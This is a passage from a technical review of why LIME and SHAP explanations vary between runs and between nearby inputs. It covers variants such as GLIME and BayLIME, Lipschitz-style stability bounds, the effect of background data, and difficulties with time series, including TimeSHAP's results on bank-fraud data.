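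This reduces run-to-run variation without changing what LIME estimates, so it needn't make the surrogate fit any worse. But it takes more computing time, an increase that Tan, Tian and Li (2023) describe as substantial in *GLIME*. By the standard-error formula above, with r = 0.1, distinguishing two slopes that differ by 0.01 takes about 3,000 masks, and a difference of 0.001 takes about 300,000. Such near-ties tend to occur when many features share one output. The procedure also needs an upper limit on the number of masks, because two exactly tied features would never separate.

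*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces LIME's random sampling with hierarchical clustering of the training data. It uses nearest neighbours to choose the cluster for the input, then fits a linear model to the rows in that cluster. With the same training data and settings, every run gives the same explanation.

Visani and colleagues note that DLIME can approximate the model badly where there are few training points. This is more likely in tables with many features, because ordinary regression on 1,000 features needs more than 1,000 rows in the chosen cluster. According to the 2025 survey by Knab and colleagues, researchers have tested DLIME only on healthcare tables.

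### Prior knowledge and a tuned width

*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) changes the regression. It combines the samples with a prior estimate of each slope, which might come from another explanation method or from expert knowledge. For a single slope, the result has the form

(1 − w) · prior estimate + w · slope fitted to the samples

where w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the samples provide more information. LIME's ridge regression works in the same way with a prior estimate of zero.

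With a fixed prior, the variation between runs is multiplied by w, so a w of 0.5 halves it. However, errors in the prior carry over into the scores. At the same w, a feature with a true slope of 0 and a prior estimate of 0.3 would get an average score of 0.15. The prior has the most influence, and the samples correct its errors least, when there are few samples relative to the number of features.

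*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) changes the kernel width. A wider kernel usually makes explanations more similar across runs, but the linear surrogate then covers a larger region and may fit the model less well near the input. The user sets the required quality of fit, and OptiLIME searches for the width that gives the most stable explanation at that level.

With many features, there may be no kernel width that makes the explanation both local and stable. Suppose an analyst wants the masks, after weighting, to keep 18 of 20 features on average. If LIME keeps each feature with probability one half when it draws a mask, the kernel must be so narrow that a million masks are equivalent to only about 50 equally weighted ones. With 100 features, no practical number of masks would be enough. A local explanation of so many features requires samples drawn close to the input.

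### GLIME's sampling near the input

Tan and colleagues traced LIME's instability on images to tiny sample weights combined with the ridge penalty. They used a kernel width of 0.25 with Euclidean distance, following a recommendation in the original LIME paper, whereas the library's default for images is cosine distance. With their formula, each additional region that a mask removes divides its weight by e¹⁶, or about nine million. For an image with 20 regions, a mask that removes half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about 2 in 100,000 random masks remove fewer than two regions. GLIME instead draws samples close to the original image.

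Tan and colleagues explained the image classifier ResNet18's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. They ran each explanation with ten random seeds and kept the image regions fixed. To compare two runs, they took the 20 highest-scoring regions from each and calculated the Jaccard index, which divides the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. The index for LIME was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, or about 11 shared regions out of 20. Results were similar for a small Swin transformer.

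Removing the closeness weights made LIME more stable at narrow widths, while removing the ridge penalty helped only a little. The instability therefore seems to come more from the extremely unequal weights than from the penalty. The default cosine distance should not cause the same instability, because it gives a mask with half the regions removed a weight of 0.50.

The version called GLIME-Binomial moves the weights into the sampling. It keeps each region with probability

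1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and gives every mask the same weight. As the number of samples grows, it approaches the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues also derived sufficient sample sizes for both methods. LIME's bound contains the factor 2^(8d), so each additional region multiplies it by at least 256, while GLIME-Binomial's grows with d⁵. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that LIME actually needs exponentially more samples.

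GLIME-Gauss instead adds random noise to the image, so it needs no replacement values for removed regions. Its scores measure how the model responds to small disturbances rather than to the removal of a region. The next table gives the average Jaccard index for both versions and for *ALIME*, an earlier variant that measures closeness with a trained neural network. For GLIME-Gauss, σ is the size of the noise.

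| σ | Regions GLIME-Binomial keeps | GLIME-Binomial, 128 → 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 128 → 1,024 | ALIME, 128 → 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9999% | 0.952 → 0.998 | 0.872 → 0.911 | 0.618 → 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.596 → 0.772 | 0.875 → 0.912 | 0.525 → 0.688 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.533 → 0.725 | 0.883 → 0.915 | 0.519 → 0.660 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.493 → 0.661 | 0.865 → 0.910 | 0.489 → 0.640 |

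The highest score, 0.998 at σ = 0.25, is the least convincing. According to the formula, a set of 1,024 masks for an image with 40 regions would almost never remove even one region at that setting. Every mask would be the complete image and every slope would be zero, so the runs would agree without having measured any region's effect. The results at σ = 0.5 and 1 are more informative, and they show that GLIME-Binomial's top 20 regions still changed somewhat between runs, even with 1,024 samples.

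With 2,048 samples, Tan and colleagues found that GLIME's surrogate explained more of the variation in the model's output than LIME's at every width tested. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's surrogate explained almost none of it. GLIME-Binomial was also more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews classified by DistilBERT. In a separate test, ten participants rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 5. GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96.

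### Variants since GLIME

Researchers have continued to change every step of LIME. The survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants, 20 of which aim to improve stability. *SLICE*, from 2024, fills removed image regions with an adaptive blur and selects features by how consistently their scores keep the same sign. *BMB-LIME*, also from 2024, replaces the linear surrogate with the average of several curved ones fitted to resampled data. *G-LIME*, from 2023, first runs LIME on the whole training set and uses the combined result as prior knowledge, much as BayLIME does. *G-LIME* therefore needs a great deal of computing before it produces its first new explanation.

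The survey gives little basis for choosing among these methods. About half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME. Comparisons with other variants often use S-LIME or BayLIME, because both have public code.

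## Changes in the explanation when the input or the settings change slightly

Even without sampling error, LIME and SHAP scores can change considerably when an analyst explains a slightly different input or chooses different background data.

### Measuring input sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the standard measure, the *local Lipschitz estimate*:

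largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, the double bars denote Euclidean distance, and x′ can be any input within a small distance of x. If moving the input by 0.1 changes the attributions by at most 0.5, the ratio is 5. No single value is ideal, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same data. For tables of categorical data, where tiny changes are not meaningful, a second version compares x only with similar rows in the test set.

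Nobody can try every neighbour x′, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst one with an optimiser. They allowed 200 trials per input for fast gradient-based methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. A short search can miss the worst neighbour and make a method look more stable than it is.

Sampling noise has the opposite effect. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.02, two inputs 0.001 apart will give a ratio of about 20 even when their underlying scores are identical. The paper doesn't mention using the same masks for both inputs, so its results for LIME and SHAP may include run-to-run variation.

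### The 2018 experiments and later tests

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that, on a dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. They also explained random forests trained on standard tabular datasets. In the Boston housing data, they found two almost identical rows with clearly different attributions.

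They then added noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probability for the digit barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably. LIME's explanations, which depend on how the software divides the image into regions, changed the most. They concluded that methods like LIME and SHAP are more prone to this instability than gradient-based methods.

These are 2018 results for small models, but later tests also found differences between methods. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple models whose workings are known. SHAP had the best local Lipschitz scores of the three methods tested. LIME was the least stable but the most accurate.

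*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared seven explanation methods on credit, bail and income data, using 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 test cases. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on average.

### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

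Critics use such results to argue that the methods are unreliable:

1. Similar inputs with similar predictions should get similar explanations.
2. LIME and SHAP sometimes give such inputs very different explanations.
3. LIME and SHAP are therefore unreliable.

The experiments support the second premise, although sampling noise may account for part of the effect. The first premise is false for some models.

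Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from age, blood pressure and kidney function. For patients under 65, it predicts 0.8 if blood pressure is high and 0.2 otherwise. For patients 65 and older, it ignores blood pressure and predicts 0.8 if kidney function is poor and 0.2 otherwise. Two patients aged 64.9 and 65.1 both have high blood pressure and poor kidney function, so the model predicts 0.8 for both. Replacing the younger patient's blood pressure with a normal value lowers the prediction to 0.2, but doing the same for the older patient leaves it at 0.8.

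With a healthy 40-year-old as the baseline, the exact Shapley values are:

| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.9 years | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 65.1 years | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The older patient's blood pressure still gets some credit because removing age means replacing it with 40, an age at which the model uses blood pressure. The two patients' attributions differ by a Euclidean distance of about 0.42 and their ages by 0.2 years, a ratio of 2.1. For patients 0.002 years apart on either side of 65, the ratio would be about 210. An explanation that gave both patients the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them.

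When the input changes slightly, a real model can also keep its prediction but base it on different parts of the input. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a classifier for film-review sentences that first selects about 20% of the words and then sees only those, so they could tell which words it used without an attribution method. They replaced 10% of the words with near-synonyms and searched for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the classifier used none of the same words. The share rose to 50.5% when they replaced 20% of the words.

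These figures come from a search for worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary edits have this effect. The classifier also sees only about four words of a 20-word sentence, so a complete change is easier than in a long text. But the results show that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. As Ju and colleagues point out, a two-label classifier would give the same label about half the time even if its reasoning were random.

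Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this problem themselves and suggested that the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer looking for faults needs to see the switch at 65. A doctor who hopes to learn about the disease wants the factors that matter consistently among similar patients, so the explanation may need to be more stable than the model.

### Stricter definitions of similarity

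Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ where the model behaves differently. One of their measures divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. The two patients' explanations look extremely unstable by this measure, because the output doesn't change at all. Another measure divides by the change in a neural network's internal layers. It could detect a switch in how the network reaches its output, but it requires access to those layers.

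Both measures use the percentage change in each attribution, so a change from 0.0001 to 0.0003 counts as 200%, although it may make no practical difference. Attributions this small are common when one output is divided among many features.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the model's raw scores for the predicted class are also close. They trained a separate image generator for each test image to produce similar inputs, which took about 46 seconds for a small colour image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained networks, while the ranking from an older measure differed between the two. They didn't test LIME or SHAP. Their definition would still treat the two patients as similar.

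A better rule is to require similar explanations for two inputs when the value function v(S) is nearly the same at both for every coalition S. Exact Shapley values always meet this requirement because each one is a weighted average of differences between two values of v. If no coalition's value changes by more than 0.01, no attribution can change by more than 0.02.

LIME for tables can break even this rule, because when it keeps a feature, it keeps only the feature's range, not its exact value. Suppose the model is f = x₁, with training values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and divided into four equal ranges. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula from the previous section, the score for x₁ is −3.3 just below zero and 3.3 just above it. Moving the input from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the model's output by 0.002 and LIME's score by about 6.7, a ratio of more than 3,000. The model applies the same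 formula to both inputs, so the jump is a fault of the method, and more samples would measure it more precisely without removing it.

### How far Shapley values can move

Lin and colleagues proved a limit on how much exact attributions can change when the model is smooth. Smooth here means L-Lipschitz: the model's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The proof for a fixed baseline or a simple average over background rows has three steps.

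1. Mask two inputs in the same way and use the same replacements for both. The masked inputs then differ only in the features kept, so they are no farther apart than the originals, and v(S) changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖.
2. A Shapley value averages differences of the form v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In the worst case, the two terms move in opposite directions, so each attribution changes by at most 2L · ‖x − x′‖.
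3. Combining the changes in all d attributions into one Euclidean distance adds a factor of √d.

The result is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The number of features, d, enters only in the last step, so the limit on how much a single attribution can change doesn't depend on it. But attributions usually get smaller as features are added. With L = 1 and inputs 0.01 apart, each attribution can change by up to 0.02. If 100 features share an output of 1 equally, each attribution is 0.01, so the change can be twice as large as the attribution itself. With 10,000 features, it can be 200 times as large.

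If every feature changes by the same small amount, the distance between the inputs also grows in proportion to √d, and the limit on the combined change grows in proportion to d.

This bound is a worst case. For a linear model with d equal coefficients of 1/√d, L is 1 and the attributions change by only ‖x − x′‖/√d in total, so with 100 features the bound is 200 times the actual change. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with a four-feature logistic regression, the largest observed changes also stayed below the bound. As predicted, those changes grew in proportion to L when the researchers scaled up the model's coefficients.

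Using the conditional average changes L in the bound to L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M measures how quickly the likely values of the removed features shift when the kept ones change. M is zero if the features are independent. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an M of about 1.5. If the model outputs probabilities and has L = 1, the constant rises from 1 to about 4, or to about 11 at a correlation of 0.99.

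Models whose output jumps, such as decision trees, are not L-Lipschitz for any L. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires smoothness only for most pairs of nearby inputs. SHAP explanations that replace masked features with zeros then satisfy the bound for most pairs too, though possibly fewer, because the model may be less smooth on masked inputs. In the medical example, the exceptions would be pairs with one input on each side of 65.

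Khan and colleagues' bound contains the factor d^(1/p), where p sets the type of distance. For Euclidean distance, p = 2 and the factor is √d again. As p grows, the distance approaches the largest change in any one feature, and the factor approaches 1. L then describes how much the output can change when every feature moves at once, so L may be larger for models with many features.

The bound for LIME depends on which version is used. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses a version that adds random noise to continuous features instead of removing them. The bound for this version is the model's largest gradient divided by twice the size of the noise, with no factor of d. Doubling the noise halves the bound but makes the explanation less local.

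### Smoother models and smoother explanations

The bounds suggest training a smoother model. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. On a wine-quality table with 11 features, they evaluated all 2,048 coalitions, so their results with a fixed baseline contained no sampling noise. Stronger weight decay made the Shapley values less sensitive to changes in the input. They found the same trend on three image datasets, and for LIME on the wine data and handwritten digits. Accuracy hardly changed, except on Imagenette, the dataset with the largest images, where strong weight decay could reduce it.

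Retraining produces a different model, so it doesn't help an analyst explain one that is already in use. The analyst can smooth the explanation instead. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that averaging a non-robust model's behaviour over nearby inputs makes its explanations more stable. They also proved that, for SmoothGrad, greater stability can make an explanation less faithful to the model. Averaging over ages 60 to 70 would give the two patients nearly the same scores and hide the switch at 65.

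*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) presents a method that divides each change in the model's output among the features, using weights based on the gradients. The user controls the amount of smoothing with a setting called temperature. Raising it makes the weights more equal, and doubling it halves the main term in the bound on the instability they cause. At a very high temperature, every feature gets the same share, so the explanation is perfectly stable but doesn't show which features matter. At practical temperatures, the method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best one tested, with similar faithfulness scores. It needs the model's gradients, so it can't replace LIME or SHAP for a black-box model.

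### Too few background rows

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists the choice of settings as something to test separately from changes in the input. One such setting for SHAP is the number of background rows.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how the size of the background set affects SHAP explanations of a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care (*An empirical study of the effect of background data size*). They drew 100 random background sets of each size and used Deep SHAP to explain the same 13,476 admissions with each set. Deep SHAP doesn't sample coalitions, so the variation among explanations at each size came from the choice of background rows.

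The next table gives their variances as a typical standard deviation per patient, in units of predicted probability. It describes the absolute value of each attribution.

| Variable | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Age | 0.107 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Sodium | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Heart rate | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 rows, according to Yuan and colleagues. With 100 rows, the attribution for age typically varied by about 11 percentage points. From 100 to 1,000 rows, most of the measured variations fall by roughly a factor of three, as the square-root rule for sampling error predicts.

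Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total importance across all patients. They divided each ranking into quarters and used the Jaccard index to measure how consistently the same variables appeared in the same quarter. The average index rose from 0.868 with 100 rows to 0.924 with 1,000. Agreement was highest for the least important quarter and lowest for the second quarter, where it was only 0.855 with 1,000 rows. A stricter score that compares the exact order of neighbouring variables rose from 0.432 to 0.644. These rankings combine thousands of patients, so rankings for individual patients probably vary more.

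An analyst who draws 100 rows once and saves them will get the same explanation on every run. But the explanation still depends on which rows were drawn, so a colleague who draws another 100 may get a different one. Using 1,000 rows reduces the disagreement but takes about ten times as long. Yuan and colleagues recommend timing a trial run with 100 rows and then using as many as the computing budget allows.

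### Different backgrounds answer different questions

Changing the kind of rows in the background, and not just their number, changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, as the first section noted.

*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) studied clinical data in which 8.8% of patients had the event that the model predicts. The SHAP values changed when the researchers replaced the usual background data with a set in which half the patients had the event. The researchers also built new models from the highest-ranked variables, and these generally predicted better when both the background and the explained cases were balanced. This result is useful for selecting variables, but it doesn't show that a balanced background makes explanations of the original model more faithful.

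Changing the background data can reverse the sign of the sum of a patient's attributions. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 0.40 for patients who had the event and 0.058 for the others. Its average output is then 0.088 over the original population and 0.229 over a balanced one. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.15, the attributions sum to +0.062 against the first background and −0.079 against the second. Both sets of attributions can be exact, because the first accounts for how far the patient's risk is above the original population's average, and the second for how far it is below the average of a group with many more events.

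The choice between the simple and conditional averages also changes the explanation. Suppose two columns of a table are always equal and average 0. One model outputs 5x₁ and another outputs 5x₂, so they agree on every real row. When both columns equal 1, the simple average gives an attribution of 5 to the column each model uses and 0 to the other. The conditional average gives 2.5 to each column for both models, because the columns carry the same information. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with two logistic regressions that differed in this way.

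Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such explanations is correct until the analyst has said what the explanation should measure. They recommend reporting the value function and the reference data with the scores.

Analysts can tell which problem they have by enlarging the background set. If explanations differ between random sets of 100 rows but agree between random sets of 5,000, the smaller sets were too small. If explanations still differ between a large random set and a large balanced set, adding rows won't remove the difference, and the analyst has to decide which group to compare the patient with.

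## Why time series and event sequences are harder to explain

Hospital monitors, factory sensors and bank accounts produce sequences, in which the same variables take new values at each time step. LIME and SHAP normally treat every variable at every time step as a separate feature. Even a short recording can therefore have thousands of features, many of them nearly identical to those at adjacent time steps.

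### More features and slower predictions

In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues explained a model that predicts how well patients recover from a brain injury. Its input covers 62 variables over 120 hours in hospital, which makes 7,440 features. KernelSHAP needed 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory. By default, it samples 16,928 masks for this many features, or 2.3 per feature. Stored in full, the masked inputs contain 126 million numbers, or about 1 GB, for each background row.

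Event logs can have even more columns. Models need numeric input, so analysts often encode activities such as "login" by giving each position in the sequence one column for every possible activity. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) uses this encoding for business process logs. One of its logs has 251 kinds of activity and sequences of up to 1,814 events, so it would need up to 455,314 columns.

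Each run of the model also takes longer on a longer sequence. A recurrent network reads one step after another, so doubling the sequence length about doubles the time. Standard attention, the mechanism in most transformers, compares every step with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the time for this part of the computation. Keeping the same number of masks per feature also requires twice as many masks in total. One explanation then takes four times as long for a recurrent network and up to eight times as long for a transformer.

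Models that forecast many steps at once reduce the computation needed to explain each step. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts based on 24 hourly readings of 14 weather variables, or 336 features. Its method divides a forecast's error among the features once the true values are known. With 64 random feature orders, it takes 21,568 model runs per input. Each run forecasts all of the next 24 hours, so the same runs provide attributions for every forecast hour.

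### Neighbouring steps share the credit

Suppose a steadily high heart rate adds 0.3 to a patient's predicted risk. If the model averages 60 one-minute readings, each reading gets an attribution of 0.005, whereas a single hourly reading would get the full 0.3. Sampling error can easily exceed the smaller scores, as it can whenever an output is shared among many features.

According to Nayebi and colleagues, SHAP has a general problem with sequences because it splits the joint contribution of many similar features into many small Shapley values. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* when explaining why a model had detected a memory leak on a supercomputer. The model used 11 summary statistics for each of 839 measurements. SHAP's explanation contained 187 features with very similar scores,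 and Ates and colleagues could not tell how many of them a user would need.

A value function that uses the conditional average can also spread the credit. It would divide the credit among 60 identical heart-rate readings even if the model used only the last one, as it would with the two identical columns in the previous section. Small scores across an hour of readings therefore don't prove that the model uses the whole hour.

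Removing one time step at a time avoids sampling coalitions, but it can miss information that steps share. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two noisy copies of the same signal. When the correlation between the copies was 0.98, removing each one separately accounted for only about half of the pair's joint contribution, because the remaining copy made up for much of the loss. Shapley estimates accounted for 104% of it on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied too much to tell the two methods apart.

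LIME can also miss parts of a long pattern if it keeps only a few features. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) considers a model that responds to a wave running through the whole series. Each LIME run picked out a different part of the wave, and only the combined scores from 100 runs showed all of it. The paper recommends combining runs in such cases, which multiplies the computing time by the number of runs.

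### Signals that could never occur

Masking isolated steps can also create signals unlike any in the training data. If a patient's heart rate is recorded once a minute and stays at 120 for an hour, replacing a random half of the readings with an average of 80 makes the signal jump between the two values about 30 times. A model that has learned to treat sudden changes as a warning may respond to these jumps, and LIME or SHAP will attribute that response to the heart rate itself.

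LIME and SHAP can create impossible inputs even when a time series is reduced to summary statistics. Ates and colleagues point out that these methods can test a model on an input whose 75th percentile is lower than its median. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) warns that adding noise to economic data can similarly break the links between successive values. *Interpretable manifold learning for T-wave alternans assessment with electrocardiographic imaging*, a study of heart signals, rejects the standard Shapley calculation for its data partly because masking destroys the signal's continuity.

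### How TimeSHAP masks and shortens a sequence

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks. These networks carry information about earlier events forward in a hidden state. If an analyst masks only the current event and leaves the hidden state alone, the current event gets all the credit, whatever happened before it. TimeSHAP masks the whole sequence instead. It arranges the input as a grid, with a row for each variable and a column for each event, and offers three kinds of explanation:

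- Event-level explanations keep or replace whole columns, so each event gets one score.
- Feature-level explanations keep or replace whole rows, so each variable gets one score for the entire sequence.
- Cell-level explanations can separate a single variable at a single event.

The replacements are each variable's average in the training data. For an event-level explanation, a sequence of 139 events has 139 features, however many variables describe each event. That is still far too many for an exact calculation, so TimeSHAP first merges old events that contribute little:

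1. Put the newest event in a recent block and all the others in an old block.
2. Run the model with both blocks, with only the old one, with only the recent one and with neither.
3. Calculate the old block's Shapley value from these four outputs.
4. If the value is smaller than a chosen tolerance, in either direction, merge the old block into one feature and stop. Otherwise, move the next-newest event into the recent block and repeat.

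With two blocks there are only two possible orders, so the Shapley value is

φ(old) = ½ · (v(old) − v(neither)) + ½ · (v(both) − v(recent))

Suppose the model outputs 0.57 with both blocks, 0.03 with only the old one, 0.55 with only the recent one and 0.02 with neither. The old block's Shapley value is ½ · 0.01 + ½ · 0.02 = 0.015. This is below a tolerance of 0.025, so TimeSHAP would merge the old events.

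Moving the boundary doesn't change the model's output with both blocks present or with neither, so each further boundary takes only two model runs. Checking every boundary in a sequence of 139 events takes 278 runs. Merging 100 events into one divides the number of coalitions by 2⁹⁹.

A small value for the old block doesn't guarantee that every event in it was unimportant. If a suspicious event 30 steps back adds 0.2 to the score and a reassuring one 10 steps back subtracts 0.2, TimeSHAP can merge both into the block and report a value near zero because their contributions cancel.

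For cell-level explanations, TimeSHAP first finds the most important events and variables. It individually scores only the cells where they meet and merges the rest into larger groups. In the paper's illustration, this reduces a grid of 60 events and 10 variables from 600 cells to 13 groups. These form 8,192 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all.

### The bank-fraud study

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP at Feedzai, which develops fraud-detection software. They used it to explain a recurrent network that detects account takeovers, in which a criminal gains access to someone else's bank account. The data contained about 20 million transactions, logins and changes to account settings.

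The pruning test used 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud. The median sequence had about 139 events, so TimeSHAP's 32,000 sampled coalitions covered only about 10⁻³⁶ percent of those possible. The test ran TimeSHAP ten times on each sequence at each tolerance and calculated the relative standard deviation, the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean.

| Tolerance | Median number of events after merging | Longest sequence after merging | Sequences short enough for exact values | Relative standard deviation |
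|---|---|---|---|---|
| no merging | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Merging reduced the variation at every step, and Bento and colleagues chose 0.025 as a compromise between stability and detail. But a relative standard deviation of 0.98 is still large, since a score with a mean of 0.10 would typically vary by about 0.10 between runs.

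Most of this variation probably comes from the sequences that stayed long. At a tolerance of 0.05, nearly four-fifths of the sequences were short enough to calculate exactly, which gives no run-to-run variation. If 0.68 is an average over all the sequences, the remaining fifth must have had a relative standard deviation of about 3 on average.

Part of the improvement may also come from the measure itself. Dividing by the mean gives very high values for events whose scores are close to zero, and merging removes many of these events from the calculation. The table therefore doesn't show how much more stable the scores of the important recent events became.

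### Do old events matter little?

TimeSHAP saves time only if the old events in a sequence contribute little. In the fraud study they usually did. The newest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average, and events more than five steps back had average contributions near zero. But in some sequences, events between 5 and 20 steps back had large contributions.

An earlier event sometimes mattered more than the newest one. In one sequence of 286 events, the transaction under review contributed only 0.001 to a fraud score of 0.84, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a series of transactions followed the change, a pattern that fraud analysts recognise from stolen accounts. TimeSHAP merged the oldest 277 events but scored the settings change separately.

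Nayebi and colleagues object that the earliest steps need not be the least important. An anomaly-detection model, for example, may respond to a fault at the start of a recording. TimeSHAP would normally detect that the block of early steps has a large value and leave it unmerged, so the explanation could still include the fault. But TimeSHAP would then have to sample coalitions from almost the whole sequence, with the computation and variation that merging was meant to avoid. The longest fraud sequence still had 1,130 events after merging at a tolerance of 0.025.

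Nayebi and colleagues also compared TimeSHAP with their own method, WindowSHAP, which groups time steps anywhere in the sequence. They explained predictions for 50 test cases from each of three clinical datasets, then altered the highest-scoring time steps and measured how much the model's error increased. TimeSHAP did worse than WindowSHAP on intensive-care records and brain-pressure recordings, but about as well on the brain-injury records, which had 7,440 features. They suggest that TimeSHAP's treatment of early steps may explain its two worse results. But the methods also group later steps differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the early steps.

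The forecasting results of Zhao and colleagues give more reason for caution. They explained three kinds of model on weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data, with 24 time steps per input. If every step mattered equally, the importance-weighted average position would be 11.5, counting from 0 for the oldest step. The measured averages ranged from 11.4 to 14.3, and no kind of model consistently favoured recent steps. However, these inputs are much shorter than the bank histories, and old events may matter less in a sequence of several hundred events.

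### LIME on longer process logs

*Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested how sequence length affects LIME and SHAP. It used XGBoost models that predicted how each case would end from the events so far, with records from a factory, a hospital's sepsis patients and a lender's loan applications.

The researchers encoded the events in two ways. Aggregate encoding counts how often each activity has occurred, so a longer case doesn't need many more features. Index-based encoding gives every position its own columns, so each new event adds features. For the loan applications, the number of features grew from 11 for the shortest cases to 1,654 for the longest.

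LIME's running time rose in proportion to the number of events with index-based encoding but stayed fairly constant with aggregate encoding. To measure stability, the researchers explained each case ten times and compared the ten highest-ranked features on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The scores below are for models trained separately for each sequence length.

| Data | LIME, aggregate encoding | LIME, index-based encoding |
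|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Loan applications | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Velmurugan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the larger number of features, which LIME's random samples cover less well. Other factors also affected the scores. With index-based encoding, LIME was more stable on the factory data than on the sepsis data, even though the factory sequences were longer. The researchers suspect that the factory models were overfitted.

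SHAP scored 1.00 on all three datasets and took less than a second per explanation. These results probably don't apply to KernelSHAP. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) appears to describe the same study, and it calls the SHAP method model-specific. For XGBoost, that would normally mean TreeSHAP, which, unlike KernelSHAP, doesn't sample coalitions.

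Yaacov and colleagues used KernelSHAP on 22 datasets, with both a neural network and XGBoost. They explained ten sequences per dataset, ten times each. For the neural network, KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets, on a computer with 32 GB. On three others, which had between 319 and 396 kinds of activity, it finished but scored only 0.23 to 0.34 on a stability scale with a maximum of 1. The researchers had chosen settings to save memory, which may have made the explanations less stable.

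LIME finished on every dataset, but its explanations tended to be less stable on datasets with longer average sequences. The correlation between average length and stability was −0.66 for the neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, which suggests that long sequences don't make LIME equally unstable for every model. For the neural network, LIME's stability score was 0.89 on traffic fines, which averaged 8 events per sequence, and each explanation took 0.06 seconds. On the dataset with the longest sequences, which averaged 152 events, the score was 0.28 and each explanation took 29 seconds. The datasets also differ in size and number of activities, so the correlation doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

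### What to put in place of a missing step

Many tools replace removed time steps with zeros, on the assumption that a zero carries no information. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, tested this assumption with ROCKET, a widely used time-series classifier. They trained it on 49 two-class datasets and used it to classify a series of all zeros. On 42 of them, it was more than 95% confident in one class.

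An explanation can be nearly useless when the model is almost as confident about the baseline as about the input. If the model gives the input a probability of 0.98 for a class and gives an all-zero baseline series 0.97, the attributions have to sum to 0.01. They explain why the input scores slightly higher than a flat line, but the user probably wanted to know why the model chose this class over the other.

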